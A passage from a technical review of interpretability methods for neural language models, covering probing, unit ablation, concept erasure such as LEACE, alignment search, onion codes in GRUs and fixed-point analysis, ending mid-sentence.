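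Part of the gap between right and wrong sentences is also unsurprising, because the output layer chooses the verb from the second layer's hidden state, and that state must favour the wrong form just before a wrong verb. The timing of the gap is more informative. The two groups diverge at the attractor in sentences that have one, but not in sentences without one.

A network can make mistakes even when it encodes the relevant information. Basque nouns have endings that mark their number and their case, or role in the sentence. Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg (2018), in *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, removed these endings and trained a network that reads sentences in both directions to restore them. When the network chose the wrong ending for a word, probes could still recover the number 74.7% of the time and the case 69.7%.

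Ravfogel and colleagues seem to go slightly too far in concluding that the state largely contains the required information even when the output is wrong. Always guessing the most common answer would score 67.3% for number and 61.7% for case on the words the network got right, but they give no such baseline for the words it got wrong. Their probes also had two hidden layers, one more than the network's output stage, so the probes may have extracted information that the output stage could not.

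### Two codes for number

A single probe trained on the states at all the words of a sentence can miss grammatical number if the network's encoding of it changes from word to word. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore trained a separate probe at each time step and tested it at every step. They arranged the accuracies in a temporal generalisation matrix, a tool from neuroscience, where entry $M_{s,t}$ is the accuracy of the probe trained on the states at step $s$ and tested on those at step $t$. Every entry is high if the network encodes number the same way throughout the sentence, but only the entries with $s = t$ are high if the encoding keeps changing.

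They built this matrix for the second layer's cell state, on sentences with the subject at step 0, an attractor at step 3 and the verb at step 6. When the network chose the right verb, the probes trained at steps 1 to 5 were largely interchangeable, and the one trained at step 4 worked best across all steps. The probes trained at the subject and at the verb worked poorly at other steps. So the network seems to have a brief code for number around the subject and a lasting one over the words that follow.

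In the matrix for wrong sentences, the probes are already less accurate in the first two steps, before any attractor has appeared, so part of the problem arises at the subject. After the attractor, their accuracy falls well below 50%, which means they usually predict the opposite number, presumably the attractor's. The paper concludes instead that the state no longer contains the information, but then accuracy would stay near 50%.

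### Pushing the state towards the right number

Since some errors seemed to begin at the subject, Giulianelli and colleagues intervened there. They used four probes, one each for the hidden state and the cell state of both layers, and proceeded as follows:

1. They ran the network up to and including the subject, then paused it.
2. They applied the probes to the four vectors and compared each prediction with the correct number.
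3. They moved each vector slightly in the direction that reduced its probe's error.
4. They let the network read the rest of the sentence from the altered state.

For a vector $h$ with probe $g$, correct label $z$ and error $L$, step 3 is

$$\tilde h = h - \eta\, \nabla_h L\big(g(h), z\big)$$

where $\nabla_h L$ is the gradient, the direction in which the error grows fastest, and $\eta = 0.5$ sets the size of the move. Suppose the probe has weights $w$ and gives "plural" the probability $p$, with $z = 1$ for plural and $z = 0$ for singular. With the usual error function, the formula becomes

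$$\tilde h = h + \eta\,(z - p)\,w$$

If the subject is singular and the probe assigns probability 0.8 to "plural", the state moves by $-0.4\,w$. If the probe already assigns high probability to the correct class, the state hardly moves.

Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on Gulordava's test sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense versions in which random words of the same grammatical type replace the originals. For the test sentence that begins "An official estimate issued in 2003", the network gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests" before the intervention. Afterwards it gave "suggests" a clearly higher probability. The probabilities of the words between "estimate" and the verb barely changed.

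The verb comes at least four words after the subject in these sentences, so the change had to persist through several updates. Probes at later steps also became more accurate, including probes on the gates, which the researchers had not modified directly. This is good evidence that the network uses the information the probes detect.

The test set has only 41 original sentences, though, so the first increase amounts to three more correct answers, from 32 to 35. The nonsense versions give firmer support, with an increase from 261 to 279 out of 369. The study also didn't try pushing states towards the wrong grammatical number, which should cause errors, or in a random direction, which should have little effect. Because the method needs the correct answer at step 2, it can test the network but can't improve it in practice. Later researchers used probes in a similar way to change the plans of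 a game-playing agent.

### Ablating one unit at a time

Probes on whole layers do not tell us which units matter. Lakretz and colleagues set each of the network's 1,300 units to zero in turn and measured agreement each time. They mostly used artificial sentences built from fixed patterns, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns, and added a large test set from natural text. Two units stood out, both in the second layer. The table gives the percentage of correct verbs, with a dash where the loss was under 10%:

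| Sentences | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boys near the car greet" | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| "The boy near the cars greets" | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| "The boys near the car kindly greet" | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| "The boy near the cars kindly greets" | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| Natural text | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Unit 776 matters only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. Ablating any other unit did not consistently bring accuracy close to chance in these harder sentences. The natural text revealed only the plural unit, so the controlled sentences were needed to find the singular one.

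The recordings of the gates and cell states show how these units work. In "The boy near the cars greets", unit 988 goes through roughly these stages:

- At "boy", its forget gate closes, which clears the cell, and its input gate opens. The candidate value is negative, so the cell becomes negative.
- Through "near the cars", its forget gate stays near 1 and its input gate near 0, so "cars" does not overwrite the stored value.
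- Just before the verb, its output gate opens and the value appears in the hidden state.

This unit has negative output weights to singular verb forms, so a negative value makes those forms more likely. Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects.

The gates departed from this ideal pattern only on the word right after the subject, where the input gate was low but not fully closed. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, in which the second noun determines the number.

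The gates also help explain why each ablation affects only one kind of subject. Unit 988's input gate opens only for a singular subject, so with a plural subject the unit's value is presumably already close to zero, and setting it to zero changes little. With a singular subject, the ablation puts the unit into a state it normally has with a plural subject.

### What controls the gates

If the number units work by opening and closing their gates at the right time, something must control that timing. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track sentence structure by training a probe to predict syntactic depth, the number of grammatical phrases still open at each word. Depth usually grows with a word's position, so they chose examples in which the two were uncorrelated. The probe explained 85% of the variation in depth and put unusually large weights on a small group of units.

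Large probe weights can be misleading when units are correlated, so they also ablated the group. This reduced accuracy on several tasks with an attractor by more than ablating random groups of the same size did. The activity of one member, unit 1150, was positive from the subject to the main verb, even when another clause with its own verb came between them, and dropped sharply after the main verb.

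The recurrent weights connect this unit to the other two. In the notation used earlier, unit 1150 contributes the term

$$U_f[988, 1150]\; h_{t-1}[1150]$$

to the forget gate of unit 988, and a similar term with $U_i$ to its input gate. The weight to the forget gate is 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming weight, and the weight to the input gate is 7.2 below it. For unit 776 the figures are 8.1 above and 16.2 below. While unit 1150 is positive, it therefore pushes both forget gates towards 1 and both input gates towards 0, which is the setting that preserves the stored number. When its activity turns negative after the verb, it pushes them the other way, and the cells can take in a new subject.

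Neither probing nor ablation alone would have revealed this connection. But the evidence for unit 1150 is weaker than the evidence for the number units. Removing it in the single-unit ablations did not reduce agreement accuracy to chance, although one might expect that if it alone maintained the gate values. Other connections can probably help maintain them.

Unit 1150 may also have a wider role. Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, gave the same network identical passages after different openings and measured how long the opening continued to affect each unit's activity. The effect of the opening halved after about three words in the two number units and after about seven in unit 1150. Unit 1150 also had more strong connections to other units' gates than any other unit in its layer. Most of the units with long timescales have no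 known function, and a search based on agreement would find only those that affect agreement.

### What single ablations miss

In "The boy greets the guy", the subject comes right before the verb. The network chose the correct verb form in 100% of such sentences, and ablating any single unit did little harm. Judging by these ablations, no unit matters here, although the network clearly uses the subject's number.

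Lakretz and colleagues used probing again to find where else the subject's number was stored. They left out units 776 and 988, trained a linear probe on the activity of all the other units at the subject, and tested it at later words. The score measured how well the probe ranked plural subjects above singular ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for chance and 0 for a complete reversal. It stayed fairly high until the attractor and then fell to zero, because these other units had switched to the number of the latest noun. The same test on either of the two number units gave high scores throughout.

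They identified ten of these short-range units in the second layer. Ablating all ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than ablating random groups of ten. Ablating any one of them alone had little effect because the others carried the same information.

Testing every group of units is not feasible. A network with 1,300 units has 844,350 pairs, and the number of possible groups grows very quickly with group size. One shortcut is to rank units by the damage each does when removed alone, then remove the top two, three and so on. But two units that can each compensate for the other's removal will both rank low, so this method can miss them too.

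The two kinds of unit may also account for the two codes that Giulianelli and colleagues found. A probe trained at the subject can draw on many units, including short-range ones. A probe trained after the attractor has to rely on the units that still hold the subject's number, probably 776 and 988. One could check this by looking at the probes' weights, which the study does not report.

The two studies also suggest different explanations for the network's errors. In the probing study, number was already harder to decode at the subject in sentences where the network later got the verb wrong. Lakretz and colleagues noticed, without measuring it systematically, that the long-range units almost always encoded the right number even when the network chose the wrong verb, and they suspected interference from the short-range units. Both explanations could be true, because the probing study used natural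 sentences, where the subject can be hard to identify, while Lakretz and colleagues used mostly simple artificial ones. A probe on the whole layer also reads both kinds of unit, so it could predict the attractor's number after the short-range units have switched, even while unit 988 still encodes the subject's.

### Nested sentences

A good account of a mechanism should predict untested behaviour. The network has very few units that can hold a grammatical number past an attractor, so it should struggle to hold two at once. It must do this in "The sons that the girl next to the fathers loves avoid the farmer", where the number of "sons" has to last until "avoid" and the number of "girl" has to last past "fathers" until "loves".

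Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, tested this in Italian. They used a model from the same collection as the English one and trained 19 more that differed only in their random starting weights. They repeated the ablations, removing units one after another, starting with those whose removal reduced accuracy most. For plural subjects with a singular attractor, average accuracy fell to chance after two removals, and every network reached chance within three. In 19 of the 20 networks, the top unit used its gates much as the English number units did, though seven of these networks stored singular and plural in a single unit, one as a positive value and the other as a negative one. The researchers also found similar units for grammatical gender.

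Removing more units reduced accuracy for plural subjects to about 10%, because the damaged networks defaulted to singular verbs. Such a default can hide a memory unit for singular subjects, since removing that unit does little harm if the network produces singular verbs whenever it has no stored number.

The prediction about nesting held for the network. When the two subjects differed in number, the network did worse than chance on the inner verb ("loves") but much better on the outer verb, even though the outer verb is further from its subject. The main number unit kept the outer subject's number throughout, so the network often made the inner verb agree with the outer subject. Without the phrase "next to the fathers", the network was above chance on the inner verb, since the short-range units can carry number over that distance. It made almost no errors when the first agreement was complete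 before the second began.

The researchers also tested whether people have the same limits. They showed 61 native Italian speakers sentences one word at a time and asked them to spot violations. If people have a similarly scarce mechanism, they should make more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, and they did. They should also make significantly more errors on the inner verb when its subject is further away, but the increase they showed was not significant. On the hardest sentences, people stayed slightly above chance, while the network fell below it. The shared difficulty with inner verbs is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because many theories of memory would predict it.

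### Erasing what a probe reads

Amnesic probing, as described earlier, removes the one direction that a probe uses. This may not fully remove a property that many units encode, so a new probe may still detect it.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, repeat the removal. They train a linear probe, delete the directions it uses, train a new probe on what is left, and continue until a probe can do little better than guess the commonest answer. They tested this on BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides, and compared it with deleting the same number of random directions. BERT's word accuracy was about 94% before any removal:

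| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 76.00 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech (12 kinds) | 92.34 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 |

The part-of-speech result is convincing because random removal did far less damage. Phrase starts were easy to decode, but erasing them did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have finished using this information in an earlier layer. The result for grammatical links is hard to interpret because erasing them removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and random removal was nearly as destructive. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the effect of erasing the property.

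Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a much smaller edit. They proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation vector. It is then enough to make the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For a property with two values, such as number, their formula reduces to

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}\;\delta$$

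where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\delta$ is the difference between the plural and singular averages, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary together (assumed here to be invertible). The fraction measures how far a state leans towards plural, and the formula subtracts that amount along $\delta$. It removes a single direction, whereas the repeated procedure needed 36 for phrase starts, which also have only two values.

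The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose a unit is always 0 for plural subjects and is equally often 1 or −1 for singular ones. Both averages are 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but a network could still recover grammatical number from the unit's absolute value. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also points out that LEACE equalises the averages over all the data together, not within each kind of task example. A linear classifier could therefore fail to recover number over the whole dataset but still recover it among, say, sentences with a plural attractor.

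If one erased grammatical number from an LSTM's hidden state but not from its cell state, the output gate could bring it back at the next step. Belrose and colleagues deal with a similar problem in deep networks by erasing the property at every layer in turn. The equivalent for an LSTM would be to erase it from both the hidden state and the cell state at every step.

Erasure can also remove too much. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained a small transformer to compute $a^2 + b$ modulo 113. Linear probes could decode $b^2$ perfectly, although the task does not require it. Erasing $b^2$ with LEACE reduced accuracy, which would wrongly suggest that the network uses it. Accuracy fell because $b^2$ almost determines $b$, so erasing $b^2$ also damages information about $b$. In language, properties such as grammatical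 number are also closely tied to word identity.

### Searching the weights for a variable

Lepori and colleagues proposed circuit probing as an alternative that looks for the part of the network that computes a variable. It freezes the weights of one block of a transformer and learns a mask that switches off some of the block's neurons. Training adjusts the mask until the outputs of the remaining neurons form a separate cluster for each value of the variable, and it favours masks that keep few neurons.

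The researcher then runs two checks. The first takes one example output for each value, assigns new outputs to the nearest example, and measures how often the assignment is correct. The second removes the neurons that the mask kept and measures the damage to the model's behaviour. For the unused $b^2$, the first check gave 54.9%, close to the 50% expected by chance, which correctly indicated that the network does not compute it. Removing the neurons still destroyed the network's performance, so the second check means little unless the first succeeds.

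Lepori and colleagues also applied the method to subject-verb agreement in GPT2-Small, a transformer language model. Using sentences with one distracting noun, they found a group of neurons in the attention part of layer 6 that separated singular from plural subjects. Removing this group made the model much worse at choosing between "is" and "are", including in sentences with two distracting nouns. Removing random groups of the same size had no such effect.

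They found no circuit for agreement in the larger GPT2-Medium. They caution that this is weak evidence, since the method can support the claim that a model computes something but cannot yet show that it doesn't. The method also assumes that the selected neurons do nothing else, which is rarely quite true. It can remove a variable but not change its value, so it cannot switch the model's representation of a subject from singular to plural. In a recurrent network, a mask on the weights would apply at every step, so by itself it could not separate storing the number at the subject from using it at the verb.

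## A network that copies sequences: codes a linear probe misses

Most of the probes and erasure methods described so far look for a property along fixed directions of the state. This makes sense if the linear representation hypothesis is right that networks encode features as directions in activation space, or as subspaces of several directions. The weak version of the hypothesis covers some features and the strong version covers all. Unit 988 in the agreement network, which stores grammatical number by itself, is a special case in which the direction lines up with a single unit.

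In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found small GRUs that contradict the strong version. Each GRU reads one to nine tokens drawn at random from 30 symbols, then has to repeat them. A marker signals when to start repeating, and from then on each token the network produces becomes its next input. The researchers trained five networks at each of six sizes, from 48 to 1,024 hidden units. The 48-unit networks repeated 95% of test sequences without an error, the 64-unit networks 97%, and the larger ones nearly all.

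Csordás and colleagues tested three hypotheses about how the hidden state stores several tokens in order.

### Learning which subspace to patch

If the third token had its own units, one could patch them and see whether the third output changed. But a variable may not have its own units. In the earlier two-unit network, for example, the units held $s + n$ and $s - n$. Rotating the axes of that state by 45 degrees gives one coordinate proportional to $s$ and another proportional to $n$, so one can patch $s$ without changing $n$.

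Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation. Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). It works as follows:

1. The researcher writes down an algorithm that might describe the network and picks one of its variables, such as "the token at position 3".
2. For two inputs, a base and a source, the researcher works out what the algorithm would output on the base if the variable had its value from the source.
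3. The search rotates both hidden states, copies some coordinates from source to base, rotates the result back, and lets the frozen network continue from there.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the network's output matches the algorithm's as often as possible.

With $Q$ for the rotation, and $d$ for a vector with a 1 at each coordinate that belongs to the variable and a 0 elsewhere, the patched state is

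$$\hat h = Q^\top\big((1-d)\odot Q h_{\text{base}} + d \odot Q h_{\text{source}}\big)$$

The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new pairs on which the outputs match. The original method fixes the number of coordinates in advance, while the method in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it. Csordás and colleagues learned which position, if any, to assign each coordinate to, because a network might use more coordinates for the first token, which is always present, than for the ninth.

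### One subspace per token, or per pair

The first hypothesis was that each position has its own linear subspace. Suppose the base is "X d Y c" and the source is "b 4 a 1". Copying the subspaces for positions 1 and 3 from the source into the base should make the network produce "b d a c". The test counts a success only if the whole sequence is right. The table gives the percentage of successes for all three hypotheses.

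| Hidden units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| One subspace per pair of tokens | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion code | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

Only the networks with 512 and 1,024 units clearly have a subspace for each position. The paper's introduction also includes the 128-unit networks, but a success rate of 1% doesn't support that.

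The second hypothesis was that a subspace holds a pair of neighbouring tokens. Pairs would help the network repeat the sequence. If it has just produced "d" and the state contains the pair "d a", the next token is "a". This isn't enough for a sequence that contains "d" twice, so the networks must also use something else. Under this hypothesis, replacing one token means replacing two pairs, the one it ends and the one it begins. Replacing both pairs worked almost perfectly with 256 units and about half the time with 128, but it failed at the two smallest sizes.

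A failed search could also mean the method doesn't work on small networks. To check, Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs that receive blank inputs during the repetition instead of their own outputs. These networks still learned the task with 64 units, and patching pairs succeeded 95% of the time. So the search can find subspaces in a state that small when they exist.

### Gates that close together

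In a network with 1,024 units, the gates of individual units closed abruptly, each at its own position in the sequence. A unit stops taking in new content when its gate closes, so different units held different tokens. In a network with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together.

The GRU equations show what this does. At each step a unit keeps a share $u_t$ of its old state and takes in a share $1 - u_t$ of new content. If we ignore the old state's influence on the new content, the token at position $j$ enters the state after $L$ tokens with weight

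$$(1-u_j)\,u_{j+1}\,u_{j+2}\cdots u_L$$

With a constant gate, the latest token would have the largest weight, because each update shrinks everything before it. The gate therefore has to close as the sequence goes on for earlier tokens to keep larger weights than later ones. If the share of new content is 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 in three successive updates, the three tokens end up with weights of 0.36, 0.18 and 0.10.

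This suggested the third hypothesis, that each token has the same direction at every position, and the size of its contribution marks where it occurs. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because one has to peel off the outer layer to reach the next.

For a small example, give the tokens a, b and c the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the three positions the scales 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence "b a c" then has the state (0.1, 1, 0.01), which one can read as follows:

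- The second entry is the largest, so the first token is b. Subtracting 1 × b leaves (0.1, 0, 0.01).
- The first entry is now the largest, so the next token is a. Subtracting 0.1 × a leaves (0, 0, 0.01).
- What remains is c.

Repeated tokens cause no trouble. "a a c" has the state (1.1, 0, 0.01), and after one subtraction a is still the largest.

No fixed direction isolates the second token. Changing it from a to b moves the state by (−0.1, 0.1, 0), and changing the first token from a to b moves it by (−1, 1, 0), ten times as far along the same line. Any subspace that carries the second token therefore also carries the first, so patching that subspace changes both. If we leave out the third token, the sequences "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb" lie in that order on a straight line. The second token alternates between a and b along this line, so a linear probe with a single cut-off can classify at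 most three of the four correctly.

To test the hypothesis on the real networks, Csordás and colleagues learned a vector $e$ for each token and a scale for each position. Replacing the token at position $j$ then takes one addition:

$$\hat h = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b$$

The parameters $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ have a separate value for each unit. In the small example, turning "b a c" into "b c c" means adding 0.1 × (c − a), which gives (0, 1, 0.11). The intervention succeeded 83% of the time with 48 units and 87% with 64. Fixing $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, which stopped the scale from shrinking exponentially, lowered the success rate to 21%.

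A plausible reason for the code is that it saves space. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, which is a lot to keep apart in 64 dimensions, whereas an onion code needs only 30 directions. However, the tokens must come out in order, and numerical precision limits how many fit. Csordás and colleagues also built a toy model in which each scale is 0.4 times the one before. Any factor $\gamma$ below 0.5 guarantees that a token outweighs all later ones together, because $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is then less than 1. All five copies of the toy model learned the task perfectly.

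### Probes that peel

Csordás and colleagues also trained several kinds of probe to recover the whole sequence from the 64-unit networks' states. A linear probe got 1% of sequences right, and one with a hidden layer got 4%. A new GRU, trained to produce the sequence from the state without receiving its own outputs, reached 25%. When it did receive them, it reached 98%, because it could use each output to determine what to subtract next. A probe built to find the largest token, subtract it and repeat reached 97%.

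The network repeats the sequence nearly perfectly, but someone who tried only the first two probes would conclude that its state holds almost nothing about the sequence. Linearity alone does not explain this, because the probe with a hidden layer is nonlinear. These probes predict all positions at once, whereas decoding the state takes a series of steps, each dependent on the last. Similarly, some states in Mamba can be read only by using the model's own weights.

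In the networks with 256 units, a linear probe recovered 89% of sequences, but patching one subspace per position succeeded only 18% of the time. Both results would make sense if the networks store tokens in pairs, because a probe can decode a token from either pair that contains it, but replacing the token requires changing both pairs. So even a linearly decodable token may not have its own subspace to patch.

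The success of the onion intervention can't by itself establish an onion code, because the intervention also works on the largest networks, which have a separate subspace for each position. With 1,024 units, it works 94% of the time. Csordás and colleagues suspect that it imitates abrupt gates by giving different units different rates of decay. The case for an onion code in the small networks also depends on the gates closing together and on the failure of the linear searches.

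No one knows how common such codes are. Csordás and colleagues expect them in LSTMs but tested only GRUs. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) knew of no one who had found a causal variable with a non-linear code in a pretrained large language model. However, most searches have been only for linear codes.

### Counters in recurrent networks

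Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for number variables in recurrent states. They trained GRUs and LSTMs to read 1 to 20 item tokens followed by a trigger, then produce the same number of response tokens and stop. The training sequences had no labels giving the number of items.

They compared two programs for the task. The first has a variable for the phase and a single count, which goes up with each item and down with each response. The second counts items and responses separately and stops when the two counts are equal. When items and responses were different tokens, alignment search with a rotation found a better match for the single count and the phase than for the two separate counts.

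The match required copying a subspace rather than individual units. In an LSTM with 20 units, the activity of two units followed the count so closely that they would stand out in plots of single units. Copying the activity of both from another run produced the predicted number of responses only 39.9% of the time, and the errors had no consistent pattern.

The GRUs' counters differed somewhat from variables in a computer program. Swaps failed more often when the counts were large or far apart, so Grant and colleagues call the variables "graded". Part of the reason may be that small numbers are more common in the training data for both the networks and the search.

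The results were less clear when items and responses were the same token, because rotations matched neither program well in these GRUs. Grant and colleagues then allowed any invertible linear map, which can stretch and skew the axes as well as rotate them, and both programs matched more than 95% of the time. A rotation keeps the variables at right angles, but a general linear map can build one variable out of others, such as the single count, which is the difference between the two separate counts. Grant and colleagues sensibly conclude only that one can recover such variables from the state and control the output with them, not that these networks contain a distinct count and phase. Even with the more general maps, a further program reached only 89.4% on the same networks.

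Méloux and colleagues argue in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) that several algorithms can fit one network even under stricter conditions. A more flexible map makes this more likely.

### When any algorithm fits

Since linear maps miss onion codes, one might let the search use non-linear maps too. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, the test becomes empty. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

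- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same state in any layer.
- For every output, each layer has some state that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, any algorithm for the task matches the network perfectly under some invertible map. Roughly, each state corresponds to one input, so a map can label the state with the value the algorithm's variable would have for that input. Every output also has a state that leads to it, so the map can send each patched combination of labels to a state that gives the required answer. The copying task nearly guarantees the second assumption, because a network cannot repeat two different sequences correctly if both leave it in the same state.

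Such maps are also learnable in practice, at least for some algorithms. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia, a family of transformer language models, and sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". They tested an algorithm with one variable, for the order of the names. With a non-linear map, the algorithm matched models of every size almost perfectly when their weights were random. It also matched trained models too small to have learned the task, though less accurately. In the largest model, with 410 million parameters, the most complex map gave a nearly perfect match throughout training, although the model only began to solve the task after about 3,000 steps. With a linear map, the match improved roughly in line with the model's performance.

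The dilemma in the paper's title is that linear maps can miss real variables, while unrestricted maps find variables that aren't there. Researchers had the same argument about how complex a probe should be. Intervening on the state does not avoid the problem, because one still has to train the map, just as one trains a probe.

### Limits on the map

Even if we allow only linear maps, which is the simplest restriction, they can mislead. The network from earlier has a state $(s, n)$, made up of a sum and a count, and outputs $s$. We can describe this state by two new coordinates, $n$ and $s - n$. This map is linear and invertible, and the two coordinates add up to the output. In state (6, 3), both coordinates are 3. If we replace the first with a count of 5 from a longer run, the state becomes (8, 5) and the output rises from 6 to 8. Every such swap agrees with an algorithm that computes the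 count and adds it to something else, but the network's weights show that the count never affects the output. The swap changes the output only because the map ties a change in the count to an equal change in the sum.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem in *Parasite Features*, which is also their name for it. It can arise when one direction separates the inputs by some property and an unrelated direction changes the output. They found a probable case in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. The hypothesized variable was whether to carry a one. A rotation could not isolate it, but a slightly more flexible map gave effective control over the tens digit using just two dimensions. Removing those two dimensions lowered accuracy only to 98.8%, so the model hardly needs them, unless other parts compensated for the loss.

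They also moved states within the two dimensions and recorded how the output changed. For grammatical number, a variable the model probably does use, the direction that separated the inputs also changed the output. For the carry, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output. Both checks would be worth running on the same-token counting networks, where two programs fitted equally well under general linear maps.

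Like ablation, patching along learned directions can put the network into a state it never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless cases, in which the network ignores the unusual part of the state, from those in which the patch activates pathways that are normally inactive.

One can test the map on new inputs instead of limiting its form. In the experiment with names, Sutter and colleagues found that a non-linear map trained on one set of names failed on sentences with different names. The new inputs must differ in kind from the training inputs, because the near-perfect matches on random networks were also on held-out sentences, but with names from the training set.

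Geiger and colleagues make generalisation the main criterion. They accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense if any map makes the two match, because the map then gives control over the network's output. But they think the algorithm explains the network's behaviour only if it also predicts what the network will do on inputs not used to fit the map. They expect contrived maps to fail this test, since nothing ties such a map to the way the network processes new input. Generalisation seems a better criterion than linearity, which would rule out the onion code in advance, but whether an algorithm passes depends on which new inputs one considers relevant.

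The onion intervention does fairly well by these standards. Its form came from looking at the gates, and it is not especially flexible. For a network with 64 units, it has 2,176 adjustable parameters, about as many as the 2,016 of a 64-dimensional rotation, which failed completely. It also succeeded on sequences that were not in the training data, though all their tokens and positions had appeared in training. Because the scale is a formula in $j$, one could also fit the intervention on the first six positions and use it to replace the token at the seventh, but Csordás and colleagues did not try this stricter test.

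## Sentiment classification: memory as a line of stable states

Grant and colleagues could copy a count from one run of a network into another, which shows that the network uses the count but not how it preserves the count between steps. Finding that out requires studying how the network updates its state.

In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) treated trained recurrent networks as dynamical systems, in which each update moves the network's state through a space. The state of a network with 100 units is a point in a 100-dimensional space. They began with the fixed points because the update is approximately linear near them, which makes it easy to analyse.

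### Finding the fixed points

To find fixed points, one holds the input at a constant value $x^*$, usually zero, and looks for states that hardly move:

$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert F(h, x^*) - h \rVert^2$$

The difference inside the bars is the step that the network would take from $h$, so $q$ is zero exactly when $h$ is a fixed point. The search starts from many states that the network visits in normal use and, with the weights frozen, adjusts each one to minimize $q$. Sussillo and Barak developed the method for continuous-time networks, but it works equally well for networks that update in steps.

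Minimising $q$ finds both stable fixed points and saddles, which attract the state along most directions and repel it along a few. Running a network without input until it stops would find only the stable ones. Sussillo and Barak trained a 1,000-unit network to remember the sign of the latest pulse on each of three channels. It had a stable fixed point for each of the eight possible memories, and most of its other fixed points were saddles. As they raised the strength of one pulse from zero, the state came closer to a saddle, then crossed to a different memory.

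Points where the state moves very slowly can hold a memory as well as true fixed points can. Another of their networks, with 100 units, had to output the average of the last two pulses, so it needed to hold two numbers. They found a plane of slow points with only two true fixed points. Over 1,000 simulated seconds the state drifted along this plane, but a normal trial lasted only about 30 seconds, so the drift didn't matter much.

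### How long a change lasts

Near a fixed point $h^*$, with $x^* = 0$, the update is approximately

$$h_t - h^* \approx J\,(h_{t-1} - h^*) + J_{\text{in}}\, x_t$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian from earlier, evaluated at the fixed point, and $J_{\text{in}}$ describes how a small input changes the next state. An eigenvector of $J$ is a direction that $J$ only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the factor by which it does so. A change along that direction has shrunk to $\lambda^k$ of its original size after $k$ steps. Setting $|\lambda|^k = e^{-k/\tau}$ gives the memory time:

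$$\tau = -\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}$$

After $\tau$ steps, about 37% of the change is left. The formula applies when $|\lambda|$ is below 1. At exactly 1 the change lasts forever, and above 1 it grows. The last column of the table shows how much remains after 175 steps, the average number of words in the Yelp reviews discussed below.

| Eigenvalue | Memory time (steps) | Left after 175 steps |
|---|---|---|
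| 0.5 | 1.4 | almost nothing |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | almost nothing |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 17% |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 84% |

A network with two units shows what a long memory requires:

$$a_t = a_{t-1} + 0.5\,b_{t-1}, \qquad b_t = 0.5\,b_{t-1} + x_t$$

Without input, every state with $b = 0$ is a fixed point, whatever the value of $a$. These states form a line attractor, so a state pushed off the line returns to it and a state moved along the line stays at its new position. The eigenvalues are 1 along the line and 0.5 in the direction along which states return to it.

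From the state (0, 0), an input of 1 gives (0, 1), followed by (0.5, 0.5), (0.75, 0.25) and so on towards (1, 0). The input arrives in $b$, but the network stores it in $a$. Each eigenvalue therefore needs two vectors. The right eigenvector $r$, here (1, 0), is the direction in which the network stores a change. The left eigenvector $\ell$, here (1, 1), measures how much of an incoming change it will store. With one term for each eigenvalue, the effect of an input after $k$ steps is

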